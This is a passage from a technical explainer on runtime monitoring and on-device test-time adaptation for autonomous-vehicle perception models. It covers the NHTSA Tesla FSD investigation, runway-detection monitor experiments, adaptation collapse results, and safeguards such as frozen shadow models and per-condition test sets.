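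Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA (2026) gave it until 23 September to answer the question about needless braking. According to Electrek (2026), an engineering analysis is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The investigation still appears to be open as of early December 2026, although the latest account is an AI-generated article in the Chinese press, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026).

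Like the robotaxi recalls, the nine crashes show that the software can fail but not how often, because a case with a timely warning would seldom end in a crash. NHTSA also believes such crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that gaps in its data and labels had prevented it from identifying them consistently. Outsiders cannot easily check, because Tesla asked NHTSA in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) to withhold marked parts of its data on eight incidents.

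### What a runtime monitor can measure

Tesla's detection software is a runtime monitor, a component that checks conditions, inputs or outputs during driving and can trigger a warning, a restriction or a stop. Engineers build such monitors in several ways, and each would respond to a different aspect of the winter street where low sun hides a pedestrian:

| Monitor | What it measures | In the low-sun street | What it can miss |
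|---|---|---|---|
| ODD check | Road, weather, light, speed and place, often through separate sensors | The sun is 6° above the horizon and straight ahead | Trouble in permitted conditions, or in conditions that no sensor measures |
| Out-of-distribution score | How far the image differs from the training images | The image is unusually bright | Mistakes on ordinary-looking images |
| Error estimate | The model's confidence, internal values or spread of repeated predictions | The model is unsure about a faint outline | Confident mistakes, and objects the model never detects |
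| Consistency check | Agreement between sensors or from one moment to the next | Radar detects something where the camera shows clear road | Errors that both sources share |

An ODD check applies fixed rules to measured conditions, so engineers can verify it like ordinary software. However, it works only if the rules cover the right conditions and set the right limits.

An out-of-distribution score compares each input with the training data, so it needs no list of conditions. Hodge and colleagues describe the usual problem as covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the correct answer for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, a pedestrian at night is still a pedestrian, even if the model was trained mostly on daytime images. A new kind of vehicle is a semantic shift, because the content of the scene has changed. This is harder to detect from simple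 properties of the image.

Consistency checks could have helped in some of the Tesla crashes. If FSD was tracking a car that then vanished from its list of objects within a fraction of a second, comparing detections over time could have raised an alarm. If FSD never detected the car, catching that failure would require another source of information, such as radar, which works far better than a camera through dust and fog. A second camera may not be enough, because two cameras facing the sun are likely to fail together.

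According to 试驾备忘录, Musk has argued that conflicting sensor data confuse a driving system, and that this ambiguity is riskier than relying on one kind of sensor. The objection is partly valid when the system must choose which sensor to trust, because a radar echo from a bridge could make the car brake unnecessarily. A monitor has an easier task because it only has to warn the driver or reduce speed while the sensors disagree, without deciding which is right. But Tesla would still have to set a limit on how much disagreement is tolerable, as with any monitor that produces a score.

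### Choosing a threshold

A simple out-of-distribution score uses only the brightness of the image:

s(x) = |b(x) − μ| / σ

Here b(x) is the average brightness of image x, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of brightness in the training images. If μ is 120 on a scale from 0 to 255 and σ is 20, an image with a brightness of 180 scores 3. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. More elaborate detectors measure many properties and use a distance that accounts for how they vary together.

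Suppose a monitor checks one image a minute over 1,000 hours of driving, or 60,000 images. Low sun blinds the camera in 100 of them. Brightness follows a bell curve around 120 in ordinary images and around 180 in the blinded ones, with a standard deviation of 20 in both groups. The threshold then has these effects:

| Threshold | Blinded images missed, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
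|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 | about 8,000 | 1% |
| 2 | 16 | about 2,700 | 3% |
| 3 | 50 | about 160 | 24% |

At a threshold of 2, the driver gets a false alarm every 22 minutes and will probably learn to ignore the alarms. At a threshold of 3, false alarms are six hours apart, but the monitor misses half the blinded images. Most alarms are false at every setting because only one image in 600 is blinded.

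A developer can try to avoid false alarms by requiring the score to stay high for a while before the system alerts the driver. But a car at 100 km/h travels 83 metres during a three-second delay, and NHTSA found late alerts in the Tesla crashes. A score that separates blinded images more clearly from normal ones helps more than a different threshold. If the blinded images had an average score of 5 instead of 3, a threshold of 3 would miss only two in 100 and cause no additional false alarms.

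The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. A false alarm that stops a car on a motorway creates a hazard, whereas one that only slows it slightly is easier to tolerate. A developer may therefore want a low threshold for slowing down and a higher one for stopping.

### Three monitors on a landing aircraft

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in aviation. Their system uses a small neural network, YOLOv5-n, to find the runway in a camera image during landing so that the aircraft can work out its position.

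The images came from a public collection of synthetic views made with Google Earth Studio. The team removed the training images that lay outside the ODD, which left 7,868 of the original 12,212. They trained the network on 6,410 images of 22 runways and used the remaining 1,458, from five other runways, for validation. Pictures of the same runway are so similar that splitting the images at random, rather than by runway, would have made the validation too easy. The test set had 2,212 images of another 79 runways.

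The team placed three monitors in series:

1. The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft was inside a defined landing approach, for example between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and within 4° to either side. The ODD also required clear daylight, but the data contained no weather or lighting information, so the monitor could not check this.
2. The out-of-distribution monitor measured four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It rejected an image if any one of them was extreme compared with the training images.
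3. The third monitor examined values from inside the network. The team recorded these values for correct detections in training, divided them into groups and drew a box around each group. The monitor then rejected a detection whose values fell outside the boxes. Dario and colleagues call this out-of-model-scope monitoring.

The team counted an output as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true runway rectangles was at least 70% of the area they covered together, which is stricter than the usual 50%. A missed or extra runway also made the output wrong.

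Three measures describe each monitor, all as shares of the whole test set. The safety gain is the share of images on which the network was wrong and the monitor rejected them. The residual hazard is the share on which the network was wrong and the monitor accepted them. The availability cost is the share on which the network was right and the monitor rejected them anyway. Per 1,000 images, the results were as follows, with the last column calculated from the others:

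| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors together removed about half of the errors, and that this was nearly the sum of their individual gains, which suggests that they catch different problems. But the monitors also rejected 408 of every 1,000 images. They removed 97 errors in doing so, while rejecting the same number of images at random would have removed about 82. The network was still wrong on more than one in six of the images they accepted.

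The out-of-distribution monitor on its own did about as well as chance. It rejected 191 images in 1,000 and caught 41 errors, while a random choice of 191 would have contained 39. The out-of-model-scope monitor caught 40 errors by rejecting 106 images, nearly twice as many as chance would have caught.

This comparison counts less against the ODD monitor, because that monitor is meant to keep the system within the conditions it was designed for. The network may well be right about images taken outside the approach path, but its developer has not committed to showing this, so the monitor must reject them to keep the system within its validated conditions. The out-of-distribution monitor is similarly justified in rejecting an image that is truly unlike the training data, but not a view of an ordinary runway in clear weather.

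### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

In a second experiment, the team altered the test images with brightness changes, fog, random noise and two kinds of blur, each at three levels of severity. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not respond to these changes. The out-of-distribution monitor responded in very different ways:

| Test images | Network wrong | Monitor rejects |
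|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 19% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 19% |
| Fog, heavy | 29% | 95% |
| Random noise, light | 32% | nearly 100% |
| Brightness, strong | 61% | 100% |

In heavy fog, the images looked unfamiliar but the network was still right about 71% of the time, and the monitor rejected most of those correct outputs. With frosted blur, the network made almost twice as many errors as on unaltered images. The monitor still rejected about the same share of outputs because the blur hardly changed the four properties it measured, so it would have given a driver no useful warning when the lens was frosted.

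Whether an input resembles the training data does not determine whether the network's output is correct. The network can generalise to an image unlike any in its training set, and it can fail on an ordinary one, as it did many times in the unaltered test set. A monitor of unfamiliar inputs is therefore a precaution that can identify cases for which the developer has little evidence, but it cannot show whether the output is correct.

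Monitoring the network's internal values comes closer to measuring error, but it worked poorly on the altered images. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the out-of-model-scope monitor missed 94% of those errors. Dario and colleagues explain that whatever disturbs the network also affects a monitor tied to it. Another possible reason is that heavy noise can prevent the network from detecting anything, which leaves the monitor with no values to check. Dario and colleagues recommend removing clearly unfamiliar images first and using this monitor on the rest.

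The percentages should not be applied to cars or even to real aircraft, because the images were synthetic, the network was small and the standard for a correct output was strict. The team also judged each image separately, whereas an aircraft or a car receives a stream of images and could combine them. The difference between an unfamiliar input and a wrong output does not depend on these details. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct outputs for safety-critical use.

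### Estimating error from the conditions

Surrounding conditions may help indicate when the network is wrong if neither the image nor the network's internal values do so reliably. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, combine all three kinds of information for a self-parking car. The hazard they analyse is a collision with a pedestrian whom the car's object detector misses.

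They work backwards from that hazard to the conditions that can contribute to it, such as fog, rain, lighting, sun angle and speed. They divide each condition into measurable bands. Fog, for example, has five, from visibility above 1,610 metres down to less than 60 metres. They put these conditions into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with a table of probabilities for each link. The network also includes the share of the training data that shows relevant scenarios, the test results, and the detector's uncertainty. To estimate that uncertainty, the software runs the detector several times on the same image, switching off random parts of the detector each time, and measures how much the outputs differ.

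During driving, the car's sensors supply the current conditions and the network calculates a confidence value. For example, suppose a detector finds 99% of pedestrians in clear air and 80% in thick fog, and the car's instruments indicate a 30% chance of thick fog. The expected detection rate is then:

0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.93

The estimate falls as soon as the instruments indicate fog, even if the detector's confidence stays high. This addresses the main weakness of relying on a model's own confidence, which is often high when the model is wrong.

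Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the method in the CARLA driving simulator, using a car with a camera and lidar while a script changed the weather. They showed that the software can produce a confidence value while the car drives, but they do not report how often a low value coincided with a missed pedestrian. Their results therefore include no safety gain or loss of availability to compare with the landing test.

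They also used simulated drives to refine the limits of the ODD automatically, and the result shows why engineers should review such rules. One learned rule excludes certain conditions above 43.79 km/h, while another permits some of the same conditions above 56.64 km/h if rainfall is no more than 1.84 cm/h. The two rules can therefore contradict each other at 60 km/h in light rain.

SOTIF entropy, a method that Peng and colleagues proposed in 2022, combines uncertainty about what the car perceives with the danger of a collision. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the possible answers:

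H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of answer i. If a detector gives 90% to "pedestrian" and 10% to "background", the entropy is 0.47 bits. At 50% each, it reaches 1 bit, the maximum for two answers. The planner can then treat an uncertain object in the car's path as more serious than an equally uncertain one on a distant pavement. Peng and colleagues tested the method with a YOLOv5 detector in several difficult traffic scenarios, using vehicle hardware connected to a simulation.

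Weighting uncertainty by danger is sensible because it saves the strongest responses for cases where an error would be dangerous. But entropy is calculated only for detected objects, so it cannot reveal a pedestrian the detector missed entirely. That kind of miss occurred on the winter street and possibly in the Tesla crashes where FSD never detected the vehicle ahead.

### A changed model in ordinary weather

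All these monitors are designed to detect changes in the conditions, the input or the model's certainty. An update can make a model worse without changing any of them. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 2 people in 1,000 on dry, cloudy afternoons, and after an update it misses 20. The road, the weather and the images haven't changed. In Hodge and colleagues' terms, p(x) and p(y|x) are the same and only the model's output is different. An ODD check and a score based on the image alone will give the same results before and after the update, because neither depends on the model.

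An error estimate does depend on the model, but it may change in the wrong direction. If the updated detector confidently classifies a person as background, its entropy is low despite the error. The boxes in the landing test came from the internal values of one network, and an update that shifts those values could lead the monitor to reject correct outputs or accept wrong ones. The developer can draw new boxes, but this requires images on which someone has checked whether the new network is right. The tables in a Bayesian network would also continue to describe the detector that the developer tested, so the calculation could still use a 99% detection rate in clear air after the updated detector no longer achieves it.

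Comparing the camera with an independent sensor is more useful here. If the radar software has not changed, the radar can still detect a pedestrian whom the updated camera model misses, but the comparison can only check what radar measures, such as an object's position and speed. It would not have exposed the error in Waymo's August 2025 release, because the cars detected the stopped school buses but drove on, so radar and camera would have agreed.

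## How an on-device update can undo the validation: experiments with adapting models

A pedestrian detector can get worse in ordinary weather without any new release if the car updates the model using images it encounters while driving. Researchers call such on-device updates test-time adaptation. In their experiments, some models improve on average but lose abilities they had before.

### What cars adjust on board

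Production cars already adjust some values while driving. An engine controller corrects the fuel mixture from exhaust readings, and a driver-assistance camera can re-estimate its own mounting angle. These adjustments change a few quantities with a physical meaning, so a manufacturer can set limits for them and check them against measurements. A perception network has millions of parameters, and no engineer could say what value any one of them should have.

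On-board learning by AI models is at an earlier stage. *Unlocking the Potential of In-Vehicle Edge AI* (2026) lists adaptive energy management, powertrain calibration and a tailored user experience as potential uses. None of these determines whether a car brakes for a pedestrian. Porsche kept the learning outside the car in an adaptive cruise control project that uses a neural network to detect early that another driver is about to cut in. The test vehicle sends data to the cloud for further training, and the improved network returns to the car only after testing.

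The Waymo and Zoox recalls and the Tesla investigation concern software that the companies built centrally, so they offer no evidence about on-device learning. A crash caused by such learning could also be hard to identify. Unless the car stores the parameters it was using at the time of the crash, investigators cannot rerun the model that made the decision, and the factory version may handle the same scene correctly.

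### Learning without labels

Many networks normalise their internal values before using them. For each channel, which responds to roughly one kind of visual feature, the network computes:

y = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β

Here x is the channel's raw value, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation recorded in training, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learned.

The simplest form of adaptation replaces μ and σ with the mean and standard deviation of the current images. Suppose a channel that responds to vertical edges had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in training. A pedestrian's outline gives 18, which normalises to 2. Fog lowers the contrast, so the mean falls to 6, the standard deviation to 2 and the outline's value to 10. The outline now normalises to 0 with the old statistics, the same as the average background, but still to 2 with the new ones.

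This correction assumes that the weather has changed while the content of the scene has stayed the same. A street lined with railings also raises the average for vertical edges, so a pedestrian's outline stands out less after normalisation.

*Tent* (2020) introduced a second step, which adjusts γ and β slightly after each batch of images to make the model's predictions more certain. The adjustment reduces the entropy of the predictions, H = −Σ p log p. This requires no labels, because entropy depends only on the predictions.

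For a choice between "pedestrian" and "background", the effect is easy to calculate. Let p be the probability of "pedestrian" and z = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is positive when the model favours "pedestrian" and negative when it favours "background". With natural logarithms, the slope of the entropy is:

dH/dz = −z × p × (1 − p)

Reducing the entropy therefore pushes z further from zero. At 70% for "pedestrian" the push is +0.18, and at 30% it is −0.18, each multiplied by the size of the learning step. The formula does not include the true answer, so the update reinforces a wrong "background" as much as a correct one. The push is strongest at about 82% confidence. Because γ and β apply to every image, a mistake on one pedestrian also affects how the model classifies the next.

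The model's own predictions are also least reliable when adaptation is most needed. In *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) measured the model's internal features for misclassified images. As the images became more damaged, these features moved further from the correct class relative to the wrong one.

### Short tests and long ones

Adaptation can make a model much more accurate. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested it on small photographs of ten kinds of object, degraded by software with noise, blur, artificial weather and other effects. They used 75 combinations of effect and severity, with 10,000 images each. New statistics alone raised accuracy by an average of 12.2 percentage points, and Tent raised it by 13.3. In the hardest condition, accuracy rose from 27% to 64% with new statistics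 and to 67% with Tent.

Tent did worse than the frozen model in six of the 75 conditions. With slight brightening, for example, accuracy fell by 1.1 points. In these conditions the frozen model was already right at least 90% of the time, so there was little to correct. Guha Majumdar and Saha also ran 256 batches in a row without resetting the model to its original parameters, and found no decline.

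Much longer runs gave a different result. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built streams of 7.5 million images in which one kind of damage gradually gives way to another, much as fog might turn to rain. They compared methods on these streams, at three levels of difficulty, and on two shorter benchmarks:

| Method | What changes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Nothing | 20.5% |
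| New statistics | μ and σ only | 28.9% |
| Tent | Also γ and β, to reduce entropy | 9.2% |
| CoTTA | All weights, with some random restoration | 19.1% |
| EATA | γ and β, with filtering and a link to the original values | 35.5% |
| RDumb | γ and β, with a full reset every 1,000 steps | 37.9% |

*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022), partly funded by Toyota Motor Europe, introduced CoTTA. The method learns from averaged predictions to reduce errors, and randomly restores a small part of the original weights at each step to prevent forgetting. It still did worse on average than a model that never adapted, and simply resetting the model periodically did better than every other method.

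The length of the test also affected whether ETA, a version of EATA without the link to the original values, did better than the frozen model. On a benchmark of 750,000 images, ETA scored 43.8% and the frozen model 18.0%. On the long stream of medium difficulty, ETA scored 1.1% and the frozen model 17.3%.

### Error accumulation, forgetting and collapse

Error accumulation is a feedback loop. The model takes a pedestrian for background, learns from this mistake and becomes more likely to repeat it.

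An adapting model can lose earlier abilities, which is called forgetting, even if every update suits the current images. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model loses general abilities that its developer had validated before deployment.

The end state is collapse, which Press and colleagues define as an adapted model becoming less accurate than the frozen one. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, use the word for a model that assigns all inputs to a few classes. Newer methods still collapse. On the hardest long stream, Lim and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 11.0% for REM, a 2025 method, against 14.8% for the frozen model.

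If a driving system collapsed completely, it would label almost everything as road or sky, and someone would soon notice. Forgetting is easier to miss because the model may still work well in the car's current conditions. *AcTTA* (2026) criticises the field for typically measuring success only in those conditions, and calls for forgetting to be a primary test.

### Ten rounds of bad weather

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts*, tested adaptation on street scenes. The task was to assign every pixel to a class, such as road, pavement or person. The models had learned from clear daytime images and then went through artificial brightness, fog, frost and snow ten times without a reset. The scores measure how well predicted and true areas overlap, with 100 as a perfect result:

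| Condition | Frozen | New statistics, every round | Tent, round 1 | Tent, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 60.4 | 69.1 | 70.1 | 39.2 |
| Fog | 54.3 | 61.0 | 62.1 | 32.6 |
| Frost | 30.0 | 44.8 | 46.1 | 25.3 |
| Snow | 4.1 | 39.1 | 40.2 | 22.4 |

In the first round, Tent was about one point better than new statistics alone. By the tenth, it was worse than the frozen model in every condition except snow. Tent still averaged 42.9 over the reported rounds, against 37.2 for the frozen model, so anyone comparing only the averages would have favoured a method that was failing by the end. Using new statistics alone gave the same result in every round because no changes carried over from one image to the next.

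The decline was slower when Lee and colleagues tested a more modern network on real photographs of fog, night, rain and snow, but they repeated the photographs only three times. In snow, Tent's score fell from 57.3 in the first round to 55.0 in the third, while the frozen model scored 57.8.

Results for DAT, a newer method that updates only a small selection of weights, show how an average can conceal a loss. In the first round of artificial weather, DAT beat the frozen version of the modern network in all four conditions. In round ten its average was still higher, at 57.4 against 53.6, because of large gains in frost and snow. But its score for brightness had fallen to 72.0, below the frozen model's 75.7, and its score for fog was also slightly lower than the frozen model's. An operator who looked only at the average would have kept the adapted model, although it had become worse in the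 condition that the original handled best.

### Fewer misses overall, ten times as many in low sun

The same pattern can be more dangerous if the loss falls on a rare condition. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in every condition when its developer validates it. The car then adapts through several weeks of mostly dull weather, with this invented result:

| Condition | Share of cases | Missed before | Missed after |
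|---|---|---|---|
| Common conditions | 99% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Low sun | 1% | 2% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 2% | 1.685% |

The overall miss rate is 0.99 × 1.5% + 0.01 × 20% = 1.685%. Among a million pedestrians, total misses fall from 20,000 to 16,850, but misses in low sun rise from 200 to 2,000.

The ODD document still permits low sun, and the car correctly confirms that it is within its ODD. But the evidence for a 2% miss rate in low sun applies to parameters the car no longer has. The car has therefore left its validated envelope, which covers one version of the system under particular conditions.

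Even with fewer misses overall, the adapted detector causes more injuries than the original if a miss in low sun is more than 2.75 times as likely to injure someone as a miss elsewhere. Misses in low sun may be more dangerous because the sun can also dazzle a supervising driver who would otherwise have braked. The overall miss rate would also exceed the original 2% if low sun made up more than 2.7% of cases, as it might on winter commutes.

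### Countermeasures and their cost

Periodic resets prevented collapse in the long streams, but they discard useful learning. Lim and colleagues ran models through the same four kinds of image damage 20 times. With full resets at fixed intervals, accuracy was 35.6% on the first pass and 35.8% on the last. Their method resets only when predictions are unusually concentrated on a few classes, and it usually restores only the layers nearest the output. Its accuracy rose from 35.7% to 43.0%.

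In a car, a full reset also restores the version that the developer tested, an advantage these scores do not measure. A partial reset leaves a mixture of original and adapted layers that nobody has tested. The trigger would also be unlikely to respond in the low-sun example, since extra misses in 1% of cases hardly change the overall mix of predictions. If the car instead returned to its original parameters at the start of every trip, the developer could test the model together with its adaptation procedure over trips of the maximum permitted length.

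Anchoring keeps the model close to its original weights throughout. EATA does this with a penalty for moving away from them, which ETA lacks. In experiments by Press and colleagues, accuracy on the shorter benchmark was 41.8% with the penalty and 43.8% without it. On the long stream of medium difficulty, accuracy was 35.4% with the penalty but only 1.1% without it.

An anchor is much less effective if it moves with the model. Many methods keep two copies, a student that learns and a teacher that supplies the answers. After each update, the teacher moves a little towards the student:

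new teacher = β × old teacher + (1 − β) × student

With the usual β of 0.999, the original weights' direct share in the teacher is 0.999ⁿ after n updates, or 37% after 1,000 updates and less than 0.005% after 10,000. A car updating once a second would reach 10,000 updates in under three hours.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement with a teacher that never changes. With CoTTA's learning rule but without its random restoration, average accuracy after 20 passes through the same kinds of image damage was 7.9% with the moving teacher and 31.3% with the fixed one. Without adaptation, it was 18.0%. With another learning rule, using the fixed teacher lowered accuracy by 0.1 points in a single pass and raised it by 14.8 points over 20 passes.

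They also tried a slower teacher, with a β of 0.9999, in the full CoTTA method. It beat the fixed teacher over 20 passes but fell well behind when the test continued to 100. A developer who stopped at 20 passes would have chosen the slower teacher, which is the wrong one for a car that stays in service for years.

Filtering, which EATA also uses, discards images whose predictions are too uncertain or too similar to earlier ones. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's version of EATA, the filter seems to have blocked most of the learning, because the results differed from those of new statistics alone by only 0.09 points on average. The method's average gain was about one point smaller than Tent's, and it harmed seven conditions, compared with six for Tent. Such a filter also lets confident mistakes through, and ETA collapsed despite using one.

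The last countermeasure is to limit which parameters can change. *The Golden Subspace* (2026) restricts updates to a small set of directions and reports an average error of 14.15% over ten rounds on the small photographs that Guha Majumdar and Saha used. In the street scenes, the EcoTTA method left the original network unchanged and trained only small added modules. It scored 62.4 in fog in the first round and 62.8 in the tenth.

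Changing a small fraction of a model's parameters can noticeably change how it drives. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) adapted an end-to-end driving model called UniAD by changing about 30,000 of its 132 million parameters, which took 47 milliseconds per frame. Heavy image noise had raised the model's collision rate from 0.29% to 0.95%, and adaptation reduced it to 0.72%, removing about a third of the increase. A bad update to the same parameters could presumably do comparable harm.

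To guard against bad updates, Fang and colleagues compare the position the model predicted a moment ago with the position the car has now reached, and accept an update only if it reduces the error. Without this test, the planned path's average error relative to the recorded path still fell from 1.38 to 1.28 metres, but the collision rate was 0.96%, slightly worse than with no adaptation.

The acceptance test may also be weaker in a car that drives itself. In the recordings, the model did not control the car, so the car's observed position was an independent check on the model's prediction. When the model is in control, the car goes roughly where the model planned, so the prediction can match the outcome even if the plan was poor. Fang and colleagues do show one simulated drive with the model in control, in which the adapted version avoided a sideswipe that the unadapted version did not.

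They also keep each adapted parameter within 0.005 of a reference value, but the reference moves a fifth of the way towards the new value after each update. The reference can therefore shift by up to 0.001 per step, or 1.0 over 1,000 steps in the same direction. In their main driving tests, they reset the parameters to their original values at the start of each recorded scene, so the results do not show what would happen over weeks.

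### Whether to freeze the model

Freezing a model's parameters does not preserve its performance when conditions change. UniAD's collision rate more than tripled when noise degraded its images, and the frozen street-scene model scored only 4.1 in artificial snow. Replacing a sensor can also reduce performance. *FIND* (Li, Hu and Duan, 2026) adapted lidar detectors to a dataset recorded with different equipment and improved 3D average precision by 3.2 points over earlier adaptation methods. Maharana and colleagues add that a frozen model cannot recover from a change its developers did not anticipate.

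However, adaptation helps most where the frozen model is weak. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's tests, Tent gained 25 points at the highest severity and four at the lowest, and all the losses were in mild conditions that the frozen model already handled well. A car within its validated envelope should mostly meet such mild conditions, where adapting can improve little and may damage abilities that were tested. In severe conditions outside the envelope, the car should be slowing down or handing over. Temporary adaptation might help it do so safely, provided that the developer has tested the manoeuvre with adaptation running and the car restores its original parameters afterwards.

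The experiments also test adaptation under easier conditions than a road would present. Maharana and colleagues note that the standard benchmarks use a fixed set of 15 kinds of image damage in a fixed order, and never introduce a new kind of object. Real changes are open-ended and often occur together.

For these reasons, a frozen model with tested central updates is the better default for a function that has to detect pedestrians. Recomputing statistics for each batch is the easiest form of adaptation to defend because it leaves no lasting change. However, it also made results worse in seven of the 75 conditions.

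A developer can also pool evidence from all the cars that share a version, as in the example of the motorway chauffeur's 10,000 customers. If every car adapts separately, the evidence for each model comes only from its own car's 200 hours a year, and matching the chauffeur's 300,000-hour test would take 1,500 years.

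## Monitoring that would catch a changed model

The pedestrian detector that adapted to dull weather is hard to catch because it seems to have improved. Its overall miss rate has fallen from 2% to 1.685%, although in low sun, which makes up 1% of cases, it has risen to 20%. Monitors of the weather or the images would not respond to this, but the developer has other safeguards, which would work as follows in this car:

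| Safeguard | What it reveals | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter fingerprint | That the model has changed | Whether the change is harmful | Very little |
| Limit on permitted change | A model that has drifted far | A harmful change within the limit | Less useful adaptation |
| Stored test set, divided by condition | Worse detection in low sun | Conditions missing from the set | Labelled images for each condition |
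| Frozen copy run in parallel | Pedestrians that the adapted model no longer detects | Pedestrians that both versions miss | Extra computing |
| Trial operation without control | The loss, before it can hurt anyone | Effects of the new version's own driving | Delay |
| Rollback | Nothing, but it undoes the change | Harm before the rollback | Loss of the improvements |
| Fleet indicators | Changes that many cars share | A change in one car | A great deal of driving |

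### Fingerprints and limits on change

A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from all of a model's parameters. With a standard method such as SHA-256, two models that differ in even one parameter will in practice never share a fingerprint. The UniAD driving model has 132 million parameters, which occupy 528 megabytes at four bytes each. A modern processor can fingerprint that much data in about a second, so a car could check its model every time it starts.

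If the model is supposed to be frozen, any mismatch with the approved fingerprint is an error, and the car can reload the approved parameters. If the model adapts, its fingerprint will differ after the first update. The mismatch then shows that the developer's evidence describes a different version, but not whether the change is harmless or multiplies the misses in low sun by ten. A fingerprint also does not detect changes outside the stored parameters, such as a loose camera mount or normalisation statistics that the car recomputes for each batch of images and then discards.

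The adaptation method tested on UniAD changed about 30,000 parameters, or 120 kilobytes, so a car could save a copy of them after every trip for crash investigators.

The developer can also limit how far each parameter may move from its approved value. This would stop the gradual drift that ends in collapse, provided the approved value stays fixed, but small changes can still add up. Suppose the model's score for "pedestrian", z in the earlier formula, is a sum of 1,000 values of about 1, each multiplied by its own parameter. If every parameter may move by 0.005, the score can move by as much as 5, enough to take it from 2 (88% confidence in a pedestrian) to −3 (5%). Parameters would seldom all move in the worst direction, but the limit does not rule it out. A tighter limit makes harm less likely but leaves less room for useful learning.

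### Dividing the test set by condition

To find out what a change does, the car or the developer can run the new parameters on stored images in which people have marked the pedestrians. If the set contains 1,000 cases in the same proportions as ordinary driving, only about ten of them show low sun:

| Test set | Expected misses before | Expected misses after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 representative cases | 20 | about 17 |
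| of which about 10 in low sun | 0.2 | 2 |
| 100 cases, all in low sun | 2 | 20 |

A rule that accepts any update with no more misses than before would probably accept this one, because five fewer misses elsewhere outweigh the two extra misses in low sun. Even someone who looked at the ten low-sun cases separately could attribute the extra misses to chance. With 100 low-sun cases, the developer could reject any update that misses six or more of them. An unchanged model would then have a 1.5% chance of failing, and the adapted one would be almost certain to fail.

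Dividing the set adds a chance of a false rejection for every condition. With 50 conditions and the same threshold for each, a model as good as the original has a 54% chance of failing at least one. Raising the threshold to nine misses reduces that to about 1%. The test still catches a rise from 2% to 20% more than 99.9% of the time, but it would catch a rise from 2% to 4% only about 2% of the time. Detecting that smaller rise takes about 1,000 cases for each condition, at which the expected misses would rise from 20 to 40.

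Testing 50 conditions with 100 images each takes 5,000 images, which a parked car could process in about four minutes at 20 images a second. Testing combinations takes many more images. The 1,125 pairs of values in the imagined ten-attribute ODD would need 112,500 at 100 images each. Developers will have to choose the combinations that matter, perhaps from triggering conditions they have already identified, and the test will miss any combination that nobody thought of.

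Each update should be compared with the approved version, not the previous one. Otherwise, a detector's error rate could rise from 2% to 3% and then to 4%, and each update would pass because each increase is small. The stored images were also recorded with other cameras, so they do not show how the updated model works with this car's ageing lens.

### A frozen copy in the same car

A car can keep the approved model and run it beside the adapted one on the same images. This needs no marked images, because the software only has to record where the two models disagree. Suppose, for simplicity, that in low sun the adapted detector misses everyone the original missed and others besides, and that elsewhere it finds everyone the original found and some more. Among a million pedestrians, the disagreements are then:

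| | Only the frozen copy detects the pedestrian | Only the adapted model detects the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Common conditions (990,000) | 0 | 4,950 |
| Low sun (10,000) | 1,800 | 0 |

Almost three-quarters of the disagreements are improvements, so a high total may mean the adapted model is better overall. The software has to sort the disagreements by condition and by which model made the detection. In low sun, the models disagree about 18% of pedestrians, compared with 0.5% in other conditions, and in every low-sun disagreement the adapted model misses a pedestrian that the other model detects.

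Even one car would produce this evidence quickly. If it meets 100 pedestrians a day, one of them in low sun, it will record a lost detection about every six days. Real disagreements would be harder to interpret, because the frozen copy sometimes mistakes a post for a person, and the adapted model may be right to ignore it. The car can settle many of these cases a few seconds later, when it is closer and both models, or its radar, can identify the object.

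The comparison cannot detect pedestrians whom both models miss. The frozen copy also becomes a poorer reference as roads, vehicles or the car's sensors change. Running the frozen copy on every image roughly doubles the computing for detection, but a developer who only wants to monitor changes could run it on one image in 30, which adds about 3%.

With the full computing power, the car could also slow down whenever either model detects a pedestrian. In this simplified example, it would miss only 2% of pedestrians in low sun and 1.5% elsewhere, matching the better model in each condition. It would also respond to both models' false detections, so the developer would have to test how often it brakes unnecessarily.

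### Trial operation, staged release and rollback

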